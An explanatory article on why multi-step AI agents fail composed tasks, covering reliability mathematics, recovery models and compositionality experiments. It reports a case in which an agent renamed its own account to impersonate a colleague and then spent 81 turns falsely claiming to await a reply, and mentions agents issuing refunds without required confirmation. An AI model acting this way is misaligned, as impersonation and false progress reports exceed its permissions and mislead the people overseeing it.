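# Reliability of composed capabilities in multi-step autonomous agents

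## Agents, component skills and what counts as reliable

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps. It chooses an action, carries it out with a tool, reads the result and chooses again. Companies now use agents to change software, manage databases and run office procedures. Most of these jobs combine several component skills, which are abilities that a tester could examine one at a time, such as extracting a figure from a document or editing a file. A composed task is a job that needs several component skills and in which later steps use the results of earlier ones.

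An agent can show every component skill in separate tests and still fail the composed task. Some of the gap is arithmetic, since the chances of success at each step multiply when every step has to succeed. Research on the subject addresses three questions: why the whole is harder than its parts, how one faulty part can make an otherwise successful job fail, and how far it helps to compare agents with the dependable machines that engineers have spent decades building from components that sometimes break.

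### One cycle of acting and observing

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. It builds the model's input, calls tools, tracks state and decides when a run ends. Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

The harness starts each cycle by assembling an input from the user's request, standing instructions, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs text, which may contain a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as open a file or query a database. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the record for the next cycle. Most of the information available to the model is in this record, so a false statement added early can still affect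 a choice fifty cycles later. The full sequence of actions and observations in one run is called its trajectory.

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes a typical harness. Its agents answer professionals' questions about spreadsheet files, using a terminal, a file editor and a task tracker, for up to 200 turns or an hour. A run ends at the first reply that contains text and no tool call, and the harness takes that reply as the answer, even if it is only a progress note. A run that reaches 200 turns counts as an empty answer and fails, while a run that exceeds the hour is excluded from the statistics. These rules can all change the success rate, though they are unrelated to skill at reading spreadsheets.

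### An invoice job

Suppose a company gives an agent access to a mailbox, a folder of contracts, a spreadsheet of accounts and a payment system, and asks it to settle the month's business with one supplier. The job has seven steps.

| Step | Skill | A possible mistake | The way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the supplier's emails | Sorting correspondence | Missing a message that replaces an earlier invoice | Search the mailbox again |
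| Extract the invoice figures | Reading documents | Taking the total before tax for the total due | Compare with the invoice |
| Check them against the contract | Finding and applying the clause in force | Using an old price | Repeat the check |
| Correct the spreadsheet | Editing cells and formulas | Overwriting a row | Restore an earlier copy |
| Decide which items to dispute | Judgement under company rules | Letting an overcharge through | Change the decision before payment |
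| Pay the rest | Exact use of a payment tool | Paying the wrong amount, or twice | Ask the supplier for the money |
| Notify the supplier | Writing | Leaving out a disputed item | Send a correction |

Reading a scanned invoice and deciding whether an overcharge is worth disputing are skills with very little in common. Designers of business software split the work along similar lines. For example, *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for invoice capture, matching, exceptions and disputes.

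What counts as one skill still depends on how the tester divides up the work. Reading a spreadsheet, for example, can take several skills. The 70 spreadsheet tasks that Garre and colleagues collected combine about three demands each, such as joining two tabs or recognising that a fill colour marks a record as invalid. In a task about a rent workbook, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 left out three tenancies that qualified only through a tenant's right to break the lease. The workbook lists those rights on a separate tab, and a filter hid one of the three tenancies. The best of the 20 model configurations tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met every grading criterion in 38.3% of attempts. The professionals who wrote the tasks started from workflows in which models had already failed them, so this figure is a poor guide to how agents handle an ordinary ledger. It still suggests caution about calling any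 step in the table a simple part.

### Faults, errors and failures

Research on dependable computing has settled definitions of failure, error and fault. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event that occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

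Suppose the supplier bills 400 boxes at €3.70 each, for a total of €1,480. A contract amendment lowered the price to €3.50 from 1 July, but the agent's search of the contract folder returns the original price list. The fault is this outdated search result. The error is the €3.70 that the agent then enters in the spreadsheet as the agreed price. The failure occurs when the agent pays €1,480 instead of €1,400. Until then the company has lost nothing, and anyone who notices the wrong price can still stop the payment.

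*TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' mistakes to their sources, gives a similar worked example in which an agent has to validate a $45,000 consulting invoice before payment. The root cause is in the second of seven steps, where the agent retrieves a payment procedure last updated in January 2024 and concludes that an invoice under $50,000 should go through the standard checks. An agent that follows the wrong procedure from there on can reach a wrong result without making another mistake.

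Many errors never cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons. The first is redundancy, whether intentional or not. For example, the payment system might compare each amount with the purchase order and reject the €1,480. The second is what the system does after the error arises. The company may cancel the order, so that no step needs the wrong price, or a later edit may overwrite it. An error is detected if it triggers a message or signal, and latent if it is present without one. The €3.70 is latent because it looks exactly like a correct price.

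The three terms also form a chain. If the extraction step passes on a wrong total, that is a failure of extraction and an external fault for the contract check that receives it. Whether an event is a fault or a failure therefore depends on which part of the job one is considering. The words "adjudged or hypothesized" also allow people to disagree about the cause, and therefore about what to repair. One person may blame whoever left the old price list in the folder, another the search that returned it, and a third the instructions, which never told the agent to look for amendments.

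*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a preprint by Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), applies this vocabulary to agents and identifies places where the older techniques fit badly. Conventional integrity checks confirm that a stored item is intact. The €3.70 would pass even though it is wrong, because nothing has altered it since the agent wrote it down. Retries also cause problems. Ordinary software makes a repeated request safe by giving it the same identifier as the original, so that the receiving system can discard the duplicate. When an agent retries, however, its model generates the request again, so the second version may differ from the first in content and form, and an identifier derived from the first may no longer match.

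### Critical and forgiving steps

A step is critical if its failure, left unrepaired, makes the whole task fail. It is forgiving if the task can still succeed after a mistake. Writing the notice to the supplier is forgiving because the agent can write again if the first notice is badly worded. Payment is critical because paying the wrong amount makes the task fail even if the agent did the other six steps well.

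How much error a step can tolerate depends more on its place in the job than on the skill it uses. Extracting figures from an invoice is a critical step when they go directly into the payment. Extraction errors matter far less when a clerk checks every proposed payment against the invoice, even though the agent reads documents no better.

A payment is also harder to undo than a spreadsheet edit. Many harnesses can save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the agent's files and record, and restore it after a mistake. Restoring it brings back the old spreadsheet, but the money stays in the supplier's account until the supplier agrees to a refund or a deduction from the next invoice. Wang and colleagues note that under current checkpoint systems a restored agent can issue the same payment twice, and that agent frameworks often don't record which external actions the agent has already taken.

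It therefore makes sense to put the tightest control on the payment. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents for small and medium-sized companies, sketches an invoice agent that extracts the data, compares it with the purchase order and the goods receipt, flags mismatches and prepares a proposal for booking or approval. The agent may not release a payment above a set threshold on its own, and may not change the supplier's master data, the company's standing record of the supplier.

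Failures at critical steps also differ in severity. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor when the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude larger. An €80 overpayment to a regular supplier is minor. Sending the month's payments to an account number in a forged email could cost more than the agent saves in years.

The number of steps in a run is a poor guide to how many of them matter. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent instead renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, and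 those two caused the task to fail.

### Capability and reliability

An agent is capable of a task if it can do it at least once, and reliable at the task if it does it every time. According to Anthropic, the same set of tests can measure "Can we do this at all?" while success is rare and "Can we still do this reliably?" once the agent passes nearly all of them.

Both notions need a definition of success. Under Anthropic's guide, an agent that says it has booked a flight succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a simulated customer-service test, likewise compare the final database with the one correct outcome, and also check that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. They acknowledge that an agent may still pass if it breaks the rules by issuing a refund without first getting the customer's confirmation. The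 invoice job would have the same problem if an agent made the correct payment but skipped a required approval.

With a rule in place, the simplest measure is single-attempt success, the share of tasks that an agent completes on one try. Yao and colleagues added a stricter one, pass^k ("pass hat k"): the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. It is the counterpart of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a task on which an agent succeeds 75% of the time, the chance of three successes in three independent attempts is about 42%, and the chance of at least one is about 98%. If an agent succeeds in c out of n trials of a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

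C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n. Six successes in eight trials give 15/28, or 54%, for two in a row.

Because pass^8 is averaged over tasks, it can be much higher than the average single-attempt success rate would suggest. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. These figures are now out of date as measures of what models can do, but they illustrate the effect. If every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row would have been roughly 2%. The actual figure was much higher because the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

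The same mixture underlies the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The research organisation METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's success from the human time. METR keeps the results current in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it warns that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can run by itself. At the 50% horizon, an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be far from 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and varied on the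 rest. METR also does not count repetition as length, so it treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that reasoning, a hundred unrelated invoices do not make the invoice job longer, but a hundred invoices that draw on one shared credit balance might.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether more capable agents are also more reliable. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task of two benchmarks: GAIA, a collection of research and file-handling tasks, and 26 τ-bench airline tasks that earlier researchers had checked for mistakes. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Overall reliability rose only a little over 24 months of releases, and it improved more on τ-bench than on GAIA. The study used only two benchmarks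 with one harness each, which limits how far its findings can be generalized.

Their definition of reliability also differs from the everyday one. They score the consistency of an agent's outcomes as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. The formula suits their purpose of separating consistency from accuracy. However, an invoice agent that overpays every month would score 1, whereas its pass^k would be 0.

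How reliable an agent must be depends on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person reviews, but unacceptable as a system that runs unattended. In their own tests on τ-bench, which a language model judged, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind of rule violation, although the newest models committed far fewer violations overall.

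Removing one difficulty from a task can still leave the success rate far below 100%. *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses a banking extension of τ-bench in which the agent starts without the bank's policy. Published success rates for leading models were around 25% on a single attempt. The best models reached only about 40% even when the relevant documents were placed directly in their input, so finding the right document cannot have been the only difficulty.

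Relating such whole-task results to component skills requires the per-step reliability, which is the probability that an agent does a step correctly given that it did the earlier steps correctly. Testing a skill in isolation may not measure this probability. For example, giving the agent one clean invoice and the current contract tests how well it compares two documents. In the invoice job, the agent has to make the same comparison with a long record of emails, search results and half-finished edits in its context, even if every earlier step went well.

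## The mathematics of a chain of steps

In the simplest model of a composed task, the agent's steps form a series system, which is a system that works only if every one of its parts works. The chance that all n steps succeed is the chance that the first succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on to the end:

P(all steps correct) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Each p is a per-step reliability, so the equation is the chain rule of probability and holds for every agent. It becomes a prediction when a tester replaces the p's with success rates from separate tests of each skill. The prediction is right only if those tests are as hard as the steps in the job and the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of another.

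### Lusser's law

Engineers call the product rule for independent parts Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a German engineer who worked on the V-1 flying bomb in the Second World War. Høyland and Rausand (1994) write in *A brief history of reliability* that the first ten V-1s all exploded on the launch pad or came down too soon, although their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. They describe Lusser as a mathematician the builders called in as a consultant, but GlobalSpec's *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* places him in the V-1 testing programme itself. An instrumentation textbook reproduced by Technocrazed gives part of the credit for the law to the mathematician Erich Pieruschka.

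According to the same textbook, the engineers first assumed that a missile would be as reliable as its weakest component, and then that its reliability would be the average of its components' reliabilities. Both estimates were too high. If nine of ten parts are 99% reliable and the tenth is 60% reliable, the weakest-link rule gives 60% and the average gives 95%, but the product of the ten reliabilities is 55%.

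If all steps have the same reliability p, the product is pⁿ. Ten steps at 95% give 60%, and the seven steps of the invoice job at 95% give 70%. Longer jobs need much better steps:

| Per-step reliability | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Wang and colleagues note that at 99% reliability per step, the chance of a fully correct run falls below one half at 69 steps. The per-step reliability needed for a target success rate over n steps is the nth root of that target, so a 100-step job that should succeed 90% of the time needs about 99.9% reliability at each step. Cutting the per-step error rate to a tenth allows a job ten times as long with about the same overall success rate.

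The number of steps in a job depends on how the tester divides it. If a tester splits each invoice step into two equal halves, the job has fourteen steps at 97.5% instead of seven at 95%, and it still succeeds 70% of the time. Readers therefore learn little from a per-step figure without a description of what the tester counted as a step, and they can't directly compare figures from studies that divide the work differently.

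The formula pⁿ assumes that every step is necessary, that no later step repairs an earlier mistake, that the error rate is the same at every step, and that errors are independent. Few jobs meet all four conditions. An agent can be more or less reliable than pⁿ, depending on which condition fails.

### Which step to improve

Unequal steps are the easiest departure to handle, because the success rates still multiply. The earlier chain of nine steps at 99% and one at 60% succeeds 55% of the time. Making the nine good steps perfect raises that only to 60%. Improving only the weak step, to 90%, raises it to 82%.

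The derivative of the total with respect to one step's reliability measures how much that step matters:

∂P/∂pᵢ = P/pᵢ,

which is the product of all the other reliabilities. Reliability engineers call it the Birnbaum importance of the part. In the example it is 0.91 for the weak step and 0.55 for each strong one, so one extra percentage point on the weak step adds 0.91 points to the total, against 0.55 for a point on a strong step. That ratio is less than two to one, and it doesn't explain by itself why the weak step dominates. The rest of the explanation is room for improvement. The weak step can gain 40 points and a strong one only a single point. Perfecting the weak step would add about 37 points to the total, and perfecting one strong step about half a point.

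When the steps are about equally reliable, perfecting one of them raises the total success rate only slightly. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, making one perfect raises the total from 60% to 63%.

A check by someone else also changes a step's importance. Suppose the 60% step is the extraction of invoice figures, and a clerk catches and corrects a share c of the errors. The step's reliability in the product rises from p to p + (1 − p)c, and the derivative of the job's success rate with respect to p is multiplied by 1 − c. If c is 90%, the step is effectively 96% reliable and the whole job succeeds 88% of the time.

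### Errors that occur together

Now drop independence, and let each pᵢ stand for the share of all runs in which step i succeeds, whatever happened at the other steps. These shares alone don't fix the chance of a fully correct run, but they do limit it:

1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ P(all steps correct) ≤ the smallest pᵢ,

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative. For ten steps at 95% the limits are 50% and 95%.

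If each of ten steps fails in five out of 100 runs, the number of successful runs depends on how the failures overlap. If no two failures fall in the same run, 50 runs succeed. If all ten steps fail in the same five runs, 95 succeed. If the steps fail independently, about 60 succeed.

If each step's error rate stays the same, a chain succeeds more often when errors tend to occur in the same runs, because one failure already ruins a run and further failures do no more harm. Backups, however, become less reliable when errors coincide. Two alternative ways of doing a step, each 95% reliable, both fail in only 0.25% of runs if their errors are independent, but in 5% if their errors always coincide, which makes the second way useless. In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen call the tendency of parts to fail together positive dependence.

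Differences in difficulty between tasks are one reason agents can complete more chains than their average step accuracy predicts. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on easy tasks and 90% on hard ones, and half its tasks are easy. Its average step accuracy is about 95%, and a ten-step chain of independent steps at that rate would succeed 60% of the time. The actual success rate is 67%, because most of the errors fall in the hard tasks. The same effect explains GPT-4o's unexpectedly high pass^8 on τ-bench.

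An earlier error can also cause later ones. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, eventually succeeded in editing code 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. They caution that part of the difference may arise because errors are more common on hard tasks.

A rise in the error rate after the first mistake does not affect the chance of a flawless run, which depends only on the error rate up to that point. But it can badly distort an estimate of that chance. An agent that errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 10% afterwards completes 37% of 100-step runs without an error. A tester who counts errors over whole runs will find an average error rate of 4.3% per step, and raising 95.7% to the hundredth power gives an estimate of only about 1%. The correct per-step rate comes from counting only the steps up to and including the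 first error in each run.

### Backups, votes and shared causes

Parts are in parallel when the system works if any one of them works. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If a step succeeds 80% of the time, two independent attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one success. Pass@k uses the same arithmetic, and in both cases the extra attempt helps in practice only if a person or a program can recognise the correct result. For example, when an invoice agent extracts two different totals, the second attempt gains nothing if nobody can tell which is right.

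A majority vote removes the need to recognise the right answer, at some cost in reliability. Three independent attempts, each correct with probability p, produce a correct majority with probability

3p² − 2p³.

At 80% per attempt, the vote is right 90% of the time. If each attempt is wrong more often than not, voting makes matters worse: attempts that are right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time. (The formula supposes that an attempt is simply right or wrong, and that right answers match one another.)

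The vote itself can also go wrong. The mathematician John von Neumann considered this possibility in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), lectures at the California Institute of Technology that were published in 1956. He asked whether a machine could work reliably when every component sometimes fails. His basic component takes three inputs and outputs the value that at least two of them share. Let ε be the chance that this component malfunctions and η the chance that any one input is wrong. The output is then wrong with probability at most ε + 3η, however the errors depend on one another. This bound is always larger than η, so errors can accumulate over a long chain until the output is worthless.

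If the three inputs fail independently and ought to agree, the chance of a wrong output is much smaller:

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Repeated voting then holds the error rate down as long as ε is below one sixth. If components malfunction 8% of the time, the output's error rate settles near 10%, however long the chain becomes. If ε is above one sixth, the error rate drifts to one half, which is no better than chance.

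Von Neumann called this argument heuristic, since a real network can't give every component three independent inputs that ought to agree. His rigorous construction required components that malfunction less than 0.73% of the time. It also roughly tripled the number of parts for each added step in the longest chain, so a chain of ten steps would need around 59,000 parts. He judged the method impractical. The final output also cannot be more reliable than the single component that produces it.

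Von Neumann removed that limit by replacing each wire with a bundle of many wires. A bundle counts as "yes" if nearly all its wires carry a signal and as "no" if hardly any do, so no single component determines the result. Between operations, extra components take votes among wires from the same bundle and correct the wires in the minority. With enough wires, the designer can make the chance of a wrong result as small as they like. The votes work only if errors are scattered at random among the wires, so his design shuffles the wires before each round of voting.

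Gács (1986) concluded that reliable computation with unreliable components requires massive parallelism, and that a machine must actively maintain the information it stores because that information decays. An agent's written record doesn't decay in that way.

Copies of a part seldom fail independently in practice. They may share a design, software, operating procedures or maintenance staff, which Rausand and Lundteigen list as coupling factors, or features that expose several parts to one cause. A common-cause failure is the failure of several parts, including backups, from one such cause. The usual way to estimate its effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures have a shared cause and disable every copy at once, while the rest occur independently in each copy.

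Suppose each of three copies of a component fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, a two-out-of-three vote fails 0.03% of the time. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), shared failures contribute 0.1% and independent failures contribute 0.024%, so the vote fails about 0.12% of the time, four times as often. Adding copies doesn't help much, since the model assumes that a shared cause disables every copy. Five copies would make the independent contribution negligible but leave the 0.1% unchanged.

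Rausand and Lundteigen report that a checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives values of β between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the devices that act on their signals. They also mention the criticism that the checklist's scores seem somewhat arbitrary. Those values come from industrial hardware and may be far too low for copies of one language model. If three copies of the invoice agent search the same folder and find the outdated price list, all three will probably enter €3.70, and the vote will be unanimous. For that fault β is close to 1, and a separate source for the price would help more than a fourth copy of the agent.

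### Recovery

A chain also becomes more reliable if the agent can repair its mistakes. Let e be the chance of an error at each step and c the share of errors that the agent corrects before they do any harm. The chance of success over n steps is then

[1 − e(1 − c)]ⁿ.

With a 1% error rate per step, a 100-step job succeeds 37% of the time without repair and 90% of the time if the agent repairs nine errors in ten. Repairing nine errors in ten has the same effect here as making a tenth as many errors.

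That formula treats repair as instantaneous. In an actual run an error may sit in the record for many steps and may do lasting damage before anyone finds it. Wang and colleagues represent the delay with a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of moving to each next state depend only on the current state. A run is clean, contaminated by an error that the agent could still remove, or irreversibly failed. The chances of moving between these states at each step are:

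| From | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here q is the chance of making an error, r the chance of removing it at a given step, and b the chance that it causes an irreversible failure at that step. A run that contains an error recovers, rather than failing, with probability r/(r + b).

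Wang and colleagues set q at 3% and b at 5%. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps, and only about 5% are clean at that point. With r at 25%, both figures rise to about 60%. Halving the error rate without recovery would raise survival only to about 31%. These numbers are illustrations, not measurements of any agent, but they are a reason to work on detection, which usually limits r.

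The simple formula gives nearly the same answer, 61%. It uses a c of 5/6, because with r at 25% and b at 5%, five in six contaminated runs return to clean.

Using one recovery rate for all errors can still mislead. A misspelt file name produces an error message at once, whereas the €3.70 in the spreadsheet is latent and produces none. If a tenth of an agent's errors are latent and nobody checks for them, c cannot exceed 90%, however well the agent repairs the errors it notices. The value of b also varies between steps and is far higher at the payment than during the spreadsheet edits.

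In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) try to estimate the transition probabilities of a Markov chain from records of agents' runs instead of choosing them by hand. Their method sorts the recorded steps into a small number of states, such as planning or reading a tool's result, and counts how often each state leads to every other state, to success, or to failure. Success and failure are absorbing states, meaning that a run never leaves them.

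If the matrix Q holds the chances of moving among the other states, then

N = (I − Q)⁻¹

gives the average number of steps that a run spends in each state before it ends, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying N by the chances of going directly from each state to success gives the probability that a run eventually succeeds. Applied to the example from Wang and colleagues, where failure is the only way for a run to end, N gives an average of 200 clean steps and 20 contaminated ones before failure. Without recovery the averages are 33 and 20.

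A fitted chain of this kind can be used to estimate, without further testing, things that a single success rate can't show, such as how often the agent will succeed within 30 steps or how much a backup search tool would help. These estimates depend on the Markov assumption, which may fail because a planning step looks much the same whether the agent's record contains the right price or the wrong one, even though the chances of success are very different. Tran-Truong and Le therefore test whether the last two states predict the next one better than the last state alone, and whether the fitted chain reproduces the observed times to success.

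A simulation study fitted chains to half of the runs from each of seven controlled systems and compared the predictions with the other half. The predicted and observed success curves differed by at most 5.3 percentage points. This is evidence that the method works when the data suit it. It is still unclear whether runs of real agents do, because the study leaves full runs from τ-bench and SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, to future work.

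### LeCun's argument that long outputs must fail

The best-known use of the product formula for language models comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Nearly all current language models are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and base each on the text so far. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. A slide from a seminar at New York University, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, gives the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct as (1 − e)ⁿ, "assuming independence of errors". It also describes the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

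The algebra is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens at a per-token error rate, e, of 1%, and about every 700 at 0.1%. But an exponential decline may not matter at the lengths people use. If e were one in a million, an answer of 10,000 tokens would still be correct 99% of the time. To show that long outputs will fail in practice, one must also show that e can't fall far enough, which doesn't follow from the formula.

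LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). Fridman asked in reply whether a model's training might pull its text back towards the truth after a slip. If so, the premise that a model cannot recover from an error is false.

Miranda develops this objection for models that work with a verifier, a program such as the proof checker Lean that checks each step and rejects invalid ones. The model can try another step after a rejection, so a two-state chain with a chance of recovery may describe the system better than (1 − e)ⁿ. Miranda proposes comparing both models with real success rates but reports no results yet. If the recovery model fits better, the important difference would be whether a system has a verifier, and there would be no need to give up autoregressive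 models. This reply is persuasive for mathematical proofs, but an invoice job has no equivalent of Lean for deciding whether an overcharge is worth disputing.

A different reply attacks the assumption that all tokens carry the same risk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, distinguish k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connections, from the rest, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. Their formula is

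P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of the key tokens and of the others. They argue that e_non approaches zero as context accumulates and that k grows more slowly than n. If k grows with the logarithm of n, reliability falls as a power of the length, which is much gentler than an exponential. If k stops growing, reliability stops falling.

The evidence Arbuzov and colleagues present doesn't establish that k grows so slowly. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context, and they describe this share as small and stable. If the share is stable, k grows in proportion to n, so the chance of a correct answer still declines exponentially, only more slowly. At an error rate of 1% per key token, it would halve about every 770 tokens instead of every 69. They acknowledge that no one has measured k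 and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that they argued for their predicted curves from supporting evidence rather than fitting them to data. For agents, k also depends on the task. A long report may depend on a few decisions, but settling a hundred invoices requires at least a hundred.

LeCun's formula can also be too optimistic. Models learn mostly from text that people wrote, but they generate answers by continuing their own text, including any mistakes, a mismatch called exposure bias. To test whether this makes errors accumulate, *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) compares a model's total error with what its average error per step would produce if no mistake led to another. That total would grow in proportion to the length of the text. The paper reports that the actual total grows faster, and that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, does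 not capture the effect.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in repetitive tasks with only one correct output. Accuracy stayed close to perfect on short sequences, then collapsed around a characteristic length, more steeply than any constant error rate would produce. Several formulas with a rising error rate fitted the 19 accuracy curves about equally well, and all far better than the exponential. A tester who measures such a model's error rate on short sequences and extrapolates with (1 − e)ⁿ will overestimate its accuracy on long ones.

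LeCun's argument therefore fails as a general proof, though it fairly describes a process with a constant error rate and no way to correct errors. Nobody has yet found a formula to replace it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory predicts reliability over long tasks.

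## Experiments on combining skills that work separately

To find out whether the per-step reliabilities in the product rule can be measured by testing each skill separately, researchers give a model the parts of a problem one at a time and then the whole problem. Models usually do worse on the whole problem than their results on the parts would predict. Training experiments suggest this is partly because practice on isolated operations leaves out situations that arise only when operations follow one another.

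### The compositionality gap

The compositionality gap is the share of combined tasks that a model fails, counting only tasks where it solves every part separately. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions of the form "In what year was the author of this book born?" and also asks, separately, who wrote each book and when that author was born. The model gets both parts right for 80 books, but gets the combined question right for only 48 of those. The gap is 32/80, or 40%. The other 20 books don't count, because not knowing one of the parts would already explain a failure.

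*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap on pairs of simple functions, such as finding a word's antonym and then translating it into Spanish, or adding 100 to a number and then doubling the result. Over four such pairs, the gap was 72% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3, with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. Each increase in size helped less than the one before, and the instruction-tuned 405-billion version showed no improvement over the 70-billion version.

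Those models had to answer immediately. The gap was smaller for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. It was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for its reasoning model o4-mini. For a similar pair from DeepSeek, it was 41% and 31%. Agents usually write down intermediate results too, so the lower figures are a better guide to how agents perform. But OpenAI has not published how its two models differ, so written reasoning may not account for the whole improvement.

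Written reasoning doesn't always help. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) tested four models that take spoken input. Each had to find a particular segment of a recording, recover the question in it and answer it. Instructions to work step by step raised accuracy on factual questions by 2 to 15 percentage points in all four models, but lowered accuracy on arithmetic in two of them.

A correct answer to a combined task is also weak evidence that a model has joined two skills. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for intermediate results in Llama 3's internal state. When the model translated a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym appeared before the Spanish word. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they detected no trace of the director, so the model may have linked the film to the year directly. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, a 2024 paper, ruled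 out such shortcuts by teaching models invented facts. In its experiments, GPT-4o and a small Llama model could not combine two invented facts, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

A model may also answer each part correctly once without reliably knowing it. *Composition Collapse* (2026) counted only cases in which the model knew the facts stably, which excluded 15–44% of the cases that one correct answer per part would have admitted. The measured failure rate fell by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so lucky answers to the parts explain some of the failures to combine them, but not most.

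### Mixing two kinds of reasoning

The gap can be large even with written reasoning if the parts call for different kinds of thinking. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines a choice based on common knowledge with a single arithmetic operation. One question lists 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and asks how many items belong in a cabinet for electrical goods. The answer is 5. Two further questions test the parts separately. The first asks which items are electrical, and the second names the electrical items and asks how many there are.

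The 61 open models in the study had a median accuracy above 85% on each part. They typically solved both parts separately for nearly 75% of the questions, but the combined question for only 42%. These are the results for three of the models and for people, in per cent:

| | Choice alone | Arithmetic alone | Both parts, separately | Combined question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 83.9 | 68.3 | 33.3 |
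| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9 | 96.1 | 90.0 | 73.3 |
| SimpleRL 32B | 95.6 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 66.7 |
| People | 84.4 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 82.8 |

When tested on the two parts separately, Llama 3.3 70B solved both 90% of the time, which is exactly the product of its two separate success rates. Its score on the combined questions was 17 points lower, so chance errors on the parts can't explain the loss.

Forty-five paid volunteers without specialist training answered the questions without calculators. They did about as well on the combined questions as on the parts, so the combined questions are not harder for everyone. The comparison is approximate because the people who answered a combined question were not the ones who answered its parts.

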